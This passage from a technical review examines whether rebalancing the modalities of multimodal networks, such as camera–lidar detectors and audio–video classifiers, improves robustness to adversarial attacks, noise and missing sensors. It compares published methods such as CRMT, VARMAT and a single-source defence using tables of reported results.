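| Fusion4CA (against fully trained BEVFusion) | 68.5 to 69.7 | – | – | None |
| Distillation (map lines) | 61.97 to 64.49 | – | – | Branch probe |
| FULLER (sensor balancing only) | 59.1 to 59.5 | – | – | Gradient ratio; removing the images |
| UniBEV (adding camera-only steps) | 60.8 to 64.2 | – | 3.0 to 35.0 | Single-sensor scores; fusion weights |
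| LiteFusion-B (against camera-only base) | 41.9 to 62.3 | – | 41.9 to 36.1 | Score without lidar |
| Reliability map (BEVFusion) | 68.5 to 69.6 | – | – | None |

On clean data, Fusion4CA and the reliability map both score about one point of mAP above the fully trained BEVFusion, and within 0.1 points of each other. Luo and colleagues train Fusion4CA for six passes with extra supervision for the camera branch, while Cao and colleagues add the reliability map to the trained BEVFusion and leave its camera branch frozen. Since the map achieves a similar gain without retraining the camera branch, a gain of about one point is poor evidence that a network has learned more from its cameras.

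Rain is the closest these tests come to partly degraded lidar. A lidar-only detector trained on the same clear Singapore scenes fell from 59.6 mAP to 23.4 in rain and 28.2 in Boston, so unfamiliar surroundings probably account for some of the drop in rain. With the broader standard nuScenes training set, CCF still beats MV2DFusion in rain, by 72.9 to 69.8. But its lead in rain over ISFusion, the detector that supplies CCF's lidar proposals, shrinks from 4.9 points to 0.1. At night, CCF leads ISFusion by 1.9 points.

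Handling a missing sensor and handling bad weather also seem to be separate abilities. CMT, which is trained with whole sensors withheld, reached 38.3 mAP without lidar in Park and colleagues' tests. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, it scored 35.7 in rain, 6.2 points below MV2DFusion, the baseline that CCF was designed to improve. But the two detectors differ in much more than their training, and CMT was already 7 points behind in clear weather.

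## Whether balanced networks resist attack better

If relying too much on one modality makes a network easy to attack, rebalancing its training should make it harder to attack. Yang and colleagues tested this on Kinetics-Sounds, where joint training had produced a network that relied mainly on audio. They retrained the network with three rebalancing methods and attacked audio and video separately.

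They also tried *multimodal adversarial training*, which uses the network's current parameters to attack the training examples and trains the network to answer correctly despite the attack. This method isn't designed to balance the modalities. The table gives accuracy from 0 to 1.

| Training | Clean | Audio attacked | Video attacked | Audio missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.643 | 0.110 | 0.616 | 0.230 |
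| Gradient modulation | 0.651 | 0.116 | 0.624 | 0.207 |
| Prototypical rebalancing | 0.689 | 0.152 | 0.649 | 0.315 |
| Gradient-Blending | 0.704 | 0.157 | 0.656 | 0.430 |
| Adversarial training | 0.656 | 0.369 | 0.632 | 0.262 |

Under audio attack, the best rebalancing method, Gradient-Blending, improved accuracy by 0.047 over joint training, while adversarial training improved it by 0.259. Even the smaller gain may not reflect better resistance, because Gradient-Blending started from a higher clean accuracy and its accuracy fell slightly more under attack than the jointly trained network's (0.547 against 0.533).

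Gradient-Blending did raise the network's accuracy without audio from 0.230 to 0.430, while adversarial training barely improved it. Robustness to a missing modality is therefore quite different from robustness to an attacked one.

The gradient modulation result is weak evidence about the effect of balance, because the method doesn't seem to have balanced the network. Without audio, the network trained with it did slightly worse than the jointly trained one.

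### Attacks on both modalities

Yang and colleagues also attacked both inputs at once, with a smaller limit on the perturbation. The table gives accuracy under the stronger of their two attacks.

| Training | Kinetics-Sounds | UCF101 | VGG-Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.268 | 0.431 | 0.056 |
| Gradient modulation | 0.270 | 0.377 | 0.069 |
| Prototypical rebalancing | 0.331 | 0.292 | 0.059 |
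| Gradient-Blending | 0.344 | 0.205 | 0.174 |
| Adversarial training | 0.507 | 0.598 | 0.409 |

On UCF101, which uses colour frames and optical flow as inputs, all three rebalancing methods made the network easier to attack. Gradient-Blending raised clean accuracy from 0.742 to 0.784 but cut accuracy under attack from 0.431 to 0.205. On the other two datasets, it beat joint training. Yang and colleagues attribute that improvement to larger margins, since Gradient-Blending gives each branch its own loss, but larger margins alone cannot explain the drop on UCF101.

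### Equal weights and larger margins

The robustness bound suggests how better balance could make a network easier to attack. The bound divides the network's lead for the correct class by the vulnerability indicators (weight times rate), and rebalancing can change both.

In the earlier invented example, lidar had a weight of 3, a margin of 1 and a rate of 2, while the camera had a weight of 1, a margin of 0.5 and a rate of 8. The table shows how changing only the weights or the camera's margin affects the bounds.

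| Change | Weights, lidar and camera | Camera margin | Bound, lidar attack | Bound, camera attack | Bound, attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Equal weights | 2 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Larger camera margin | 3 and 1 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Both changes | 2 and 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Equal indicators | 4 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.40 |

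Equal weights make lidar harder to attack but cut the camera's bound by more than half, because the camera's margin changes quickly when someone alters the image and the network now gives that margin twice as much weight as before. Raising the camera's margin without changing the weights improves every bound because it increases the total lead.

Balancing the weights and strengthening the margins are therefore different goals. Combining them leaves the camera slightly easier to attack than it was originally, at 0.38 compared with 0.44. With the original margins, the weaker of the two single-sensor bounds is highest when the *indicators* are equal, which requires giving lidar four times the camera's weight and makes the weights less balanced than before.

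A larger margin also helps only if the branch doesn't become proportionally more sensitive. Suppose training quadruples the camera's margin just by making all its features four times as large. The margin rises to 2, but the rate rises to 32, and the camera's bound falls from 0.44 to 0.16, a drop that wouldn't show up in clean accuracy.

Something similar may have happened on UCF101. In the earlier branch tests, joint training left the optical-flow branch much weaker than the colour branch. An attacker gains little by altering an input that the network hardly uses. Once Gradient-Blending has trained the network to use optical flow, perturbing the flow could do much more damage. This is a conjecture, since Yang and colleagues compared vulnerability indicators for joint training, adversarial training and their own method, but not for Gradient-Blending.

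### Training for larger margins first

Yang and colleagues' own method, *Certifiable Robust Multi-modal Training* (CRMT), handles margins and weights separately. In an ordinary linear output layer, the same parameters determine both, so improving one can spoil the other. CRMT gives each modality a classifier whose class vectors $\tilde W_k^{(m)}$ have length one and are at right angles to each other, and puts the weights in separate numbers $a_k^{(m)}$:

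$$\tilde h_k = a_k^{(1)}\,\tilde W_k^{(1)}\phi_1(x_1) + a_k^{(2)}\,\tilde W_k^{(2)}\phi_2(x_2) + \tilde b_k .$$

Training then has two steps. Step 1 trains the whole network on the usual classification loss plus a term that enlarges the smaller margin. Writing $s_k^{(m)} = \tilde W_k^{(m)}\phi_m(x_m)$ for modality $m$'s score for class $k$, the extra term for one example is

$$\log \sum_{m=1}^{2} \frac{\sum_{k\neq y} \exp\big(s_k^{(m)}\big)}{\exp\big(s_y^{(m)}\big)} .$$

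With only two classes, each modality contributes $e^{-\text{lead}}$ to the outer sum, where the lead is its score for the correct class minus its score for the other. If audio leads by 3 and video by 0.5, the contributions are 0.05 and 0.61. Video therefore receives about 92 per cent of the training signal, although nothing slows the audio branch.

Step 2 freezes the branches and classifiers and adjusts only the weights $a_k^{(m)}$ to raise the average robustness bound. The weights that do this best can be very unequal, as in inverse-variance weighting. In the lidar and camera example, the bound for an attack on both sensors is highest when each sensor's weight is proportional to its margin divided by the square of its rate. Lidar would then get 32 times the camera's weight, and the bound would rise from 0.35 to 0.50.

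The table compares CRMT, adversarial training and a combination of the two. The single-modality attacks again have a larger limit than the attacks on both modalities.

| Test | Joint training | CRMT | Adversarial training | CRMT with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-Sounds, clean | 0.643 | 0.758 | 0.656 | 0.762 |
| Kinetics-Sounds, audio attacked | 0.110 | 0.327 | 0.369 | 0.464 |
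| Kinetics-Sounds, video attacked | 0.616 | 0.682 | 0.632 | 0.698 |
| Kinetics-Sounds, both attacked | 0.268 | 0.468 | 0.507 | 0.602 |
| UCF101, both attacked | 0.431 | 0.433 | 0.598 | 0.602 |
| VGG-Sound, both attacked | 0.056 | 0.124 | 0.409 | 0.414 |

On Kinetics-Sounds, CRMT alone tripled accuracy under audio attack, to 0.327, and raised accuracy without audio from 0.230 to 0.591. This is the best evidence that strengthening a neglected branch can make a network harder to attack. But the result doesn't carry over well to the other datasets. On UCF101, CRMT alone made almost no difference. Adding it to adversarial training raised accuracy by 0.095 on Kinetics-Sounds but by only 0.004 or 0.005 on the other datasets, where most of the robustness came from adversarial training.

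The weak point also remained. With CRMT and adversarial training together, attacking the audio still cost 0.298, while attacking the video cost 0.064.

Tests on UCF101 that isolated each part of the method support the order of the steps. Each of the two steps improved robustness, but the orthogonal classifiers alone did not. Adjusting the weights without first improving the branches only slightly reduced the imbalance between the indicators.

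CRMT's bound assumes late fusion, and the method helped less in a network that exchanges features between its branches in the middle layers. In that network, accuracy with both modalities attacked rose only from 0.321 to 0.336, and clean accuracy hardly changed. Most camera–lidar detectors also fuse their sensors in the middle of the network, so this result is more relevant to driving than CRMT's main results, although it comes from sound and video.

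### Penalizing sensitivity

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, reduce the other part of the vulnerability indicator, the rate at which each modality affects the result. Their method, VARMAT, starts by estimating how much damage a small attack on each modality could do. The attack changes the modality's features $x_m$ by a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of their size. To a first approximation, the loss $\mathcal L$ then rises by $\lambda$ times

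$$v_m = \|\nabla_{x_m}\mathcal{L}\|\;\|x_m\| .$$

A modality with a gradient of size 0.2 and features of size 10 has a vulnerability of 2, while one with a gradient of size 0.5 and features of size 2 has a vulnerability of 1, despite its steeper gradient.

VARMAT adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the gradient sizes to adversarial training. The penalty leaves out the size of the features because the network could otherwise lower it by shrinking its features towards zero instead of becoming less sensitive. The method doesn't measure reliance or try to equalise it.

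The paper reports gains of 12.73, 22.21 and 11.19 percentage points on three datasets. Each is the largest for its dataset across combinations of four kinds of adversarial training and several attacks. The table shows the share of examples that the network classified correctly both before and after the attack.

| Dataset | Inputs | Adversarial training, per cent | With VARMAT, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
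| CMU-MOSEI | Text, sound and video | 55.76 | 68.49 |
| UR-FUNNY | Text, sound and video | 35.82 | 58.03 |
| AVMNIST | Images and sound | 1.55 | 12.74 |

Even with the last gain, the network fails on seven of every eight examples, and clean accuracy fell from 67.72 to 62.16 per cent in the same comparison. The benefit was much smaller with some other kinds of adversarial training; with one of them, the largest gain on AVMNIST was 2.25 points.

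Concentrating on the most vulnerable modality worked less well than protecting all of them. On CMU-MOSEI, that modality was video, although text carries most of the information. Three of the four kinds of adversarial training gave worse results when Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attacked only video during training than when they attacked every modality. Penalizing only the most vulnerable modality also did worse than the full method in all four cases. A defender who knows which modality is weakest may therefore still need to protect the others.

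Most of these attacks alter the features inside the network rather than the text, sound or video, and a network that resists them can still do badly when the inputs are altered. In one comparison, a version of the penalty that included feature size scored 72.80 per cent when the attack altered features but 2.76 per cent when it altered inputs. VARMAT scored 65.58 per cent against the feature attack and 53.67 per cent against the input attack, but with another kind of adversarial training its score against the input attack was only 9.58 per cent.

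### Noise is a different test

Multimodal Negative Learning is also based on a robustness bound. In this method, the weaker branch learns from the stronger one only which wrong answers are unlikely. Gong and colleagues adapted Yang and colleagues' bound to networks that average the branches' class scores, and they aim to raise the bound by increasing the weaker branch's margin.

To avoid reducing that margin, they let a branch act as teacher only if it has both the higher probability for the correct class and the larger margin. Suppose branch A gives three classes probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and branch B gives them 0.45, 0.28 and 0.27, with the correct class first. A gives the correct class a higher probability, but its margin is only 0.05, while B's is 0.17. If B kept its 0.45 and copied A's nine-to-one split between the wrong classes, it would give the second class 0.495 and get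 the answer wrong.

The paper's main experiments use random noise rather than attacks. The table shows the method's gain over ordinary late fusion, in percentage points, with Gaussian noise in the image inputs and comparable disturbances in text and sound.

| Dataset | No noise | Moderate noise | Strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVSA (images and text) | 2.6 | 10.6 | 7.9 |
| Food-101 (images and text) | 2.1 | 6.7 | 4.1 |
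| NYU Depth V2 (colour and depth) | 1.0 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| CREMA-D (sound and video) | 5.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

On the first three datasets, the method helped more on noisy inputs than on clean ones, so it seems to have made the networks more robust to noise. On CREMA-D, the gains are about the same in all conditions, so better accuracy on clean clips could explain all of them. The method added at most 2.4 points to a stronger baseline that already adjusts the branches' weights for each example, and in one case it lowered accuracy slightly. Gong and colleagues suggest that such baselines reduce the weight of the weaker branch, so a larger margin in that branch has less effect.

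Xu, Kou and colleagues (2025), in *Contribution-Guided Asymmetric Learning for Robust Multimodal Fusion under Imbalance and Noise*, give stronger updates to the modality that currently contributes most and compress the features of the other modalities more heavily. They report 69.75 per cent accuracy on MVSA with strong salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, compared with 61.04 per cent for an earlier method. Their abstract describes these tests as "various attack strategies", although the noise is random and not designed to make the network fail.

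Random noise does much less damage than an attack of the same size because it rarely points in the most damaging direction. In a linear model with $d$ inputs, noise typically shifts the score by about $1/\sqrt d$ as much as the attack does. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that ratio is about 1/390.

Yang and colleagues' results confirm that adding noise is a poor substitute for an attack when testing robustness. When they added Gaussian noise to both modalities on Kinetics-Sounds, Gradient-Blending scored 0.462, below joint training's 0.525, although it had scored higher than joint training under attack. Adversarial training scored 0.524 with noise, almost the same as joint training, so a noise test would not have revealed its benefit under attack.

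### Camera–lidar detectors under attack

No published study appears to have tested attacks on a camera–lidar detector before and after rebalancing. The existing attack results come from sound, video, text and image classifiers whose inputs or features were altered digitally, so they don't cover misplaced bounding boxes or forged and deleted lidar points.

Driving papers test related questions. The sensor-loss tests in *MambaFusion* use no false data. *ATLAS* (2026) simulates injecting and removing lidar points in real driving sequences, and tests camera–lidar detectors among others. Running the same attacks on two versions of one detector, with and without a stronger camera branch, would provide half of the missing experiment.

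The closest experiment on training is an older one, in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (2020). Wang, Wu and colleagues trained detectors against attacks on the camera, on lidar or on both. The detectors draw 2D boxes in the camera image, using the image and a depth map made from lidar. The camera was the more informative sensor for this task, with an mAP of 32.2 alone compared with 23.8 for lidar.

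Training against attacks on one sensor generally made the detectors easier to attack through the other. The effect was strongest when the training attacks covered the whole image. Training on those attacks also cut the early-fusion detector's mAP on clean data from 36.1 to 20.0. Often, single-sensor training did not protect even the sensor it targeted. Training against attacks on both sensors reduced these problems but improved robustness only slightly.

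One possible reason, based on the bound, is that a network can resist image attacks not only by making its image branch less sensitive but also by relying more on lidar, which raises lidar's indicator. Wang, Wu and colleagues did not measure reliance, so their results cannot confirm this. The results do show that adversarial training, which helped a lot with sound and video, may not help a driving detector as much.

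Their comparison of early and late fusion weakly suggests that balance helps. Before adversarial training, the early-fusion detector resisted attacks on the whole image much better than the late-fusion one, and in linear networks, early fusion learns both inputs more evenly. But the two detectors performed about the same under the other three kinds of attack in the main comparison, and they differ in other ways besides balance.

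A driving test would have to attack both sensors because the more vulnerable one varies between detectors. *AdvMTO* (2026) describes objects designed to go undetected. Replacing only the lidar data with data from such an object hid it from BEVFusion more effectively than replacing only the camera image, while the reverse was true for DeepInteraction. This fits the earlier removal tests, in which DeepInteraction lost more accuracy without cameras than BEVFusion did. With only two detectors, the match could easily be a coincidence. The comparison is also uneven, because the camera data reflected changes to the object's colour and shape, while the lidar data reflected only changes to its shape.

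### Recognizing the false sensor

A network might also resist attack by identifying which sensor to ignore. Zhou and colleagues recommend that camera–radar systems check whether the sensors agree and, if they disagree, use the one that is still reliable, but they do not test this defence.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) built and tested a defense against attacks on a single input in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*. They froze the branches of a trained network and added a small network that compares the branches' features and estimates the probability that each input is the one that disagrees with the others. With three inputs, the new fusion layer has four parts. One part uses all the inputs, and each of the others leaves out a different input. The estimated probabilities set each part's weight, so if lidar is probably the input that disagrees, the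 part without lidar gets most of the weight.

They trained the new layers on attacked examples and tested them on KITTI, using a camera image, a lidar depth map and a depth map computed from stereo cameras as inputs. They report object detection gains of 19.7 to 48.2 per cent over earlier defences when an attacker corrupts one input, with no loss of accuracy on clean data. The gains hold even when the attacker knows about the defence.

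This defence depends on each branch being useful, though it does not rebalance them. If a detector finds almost nothing without lidar, recognizing that the lidar data is false will not help it find the car. A better camera branch would give the detector something to fall back on. An ordinary vehicle with one camera system and one lidar also lacks a third input to settle disagreements between them. If the camera shows a pedestrian and the lidar shows an empty road, the disagreement alone does not reveal which sensor is wrong.
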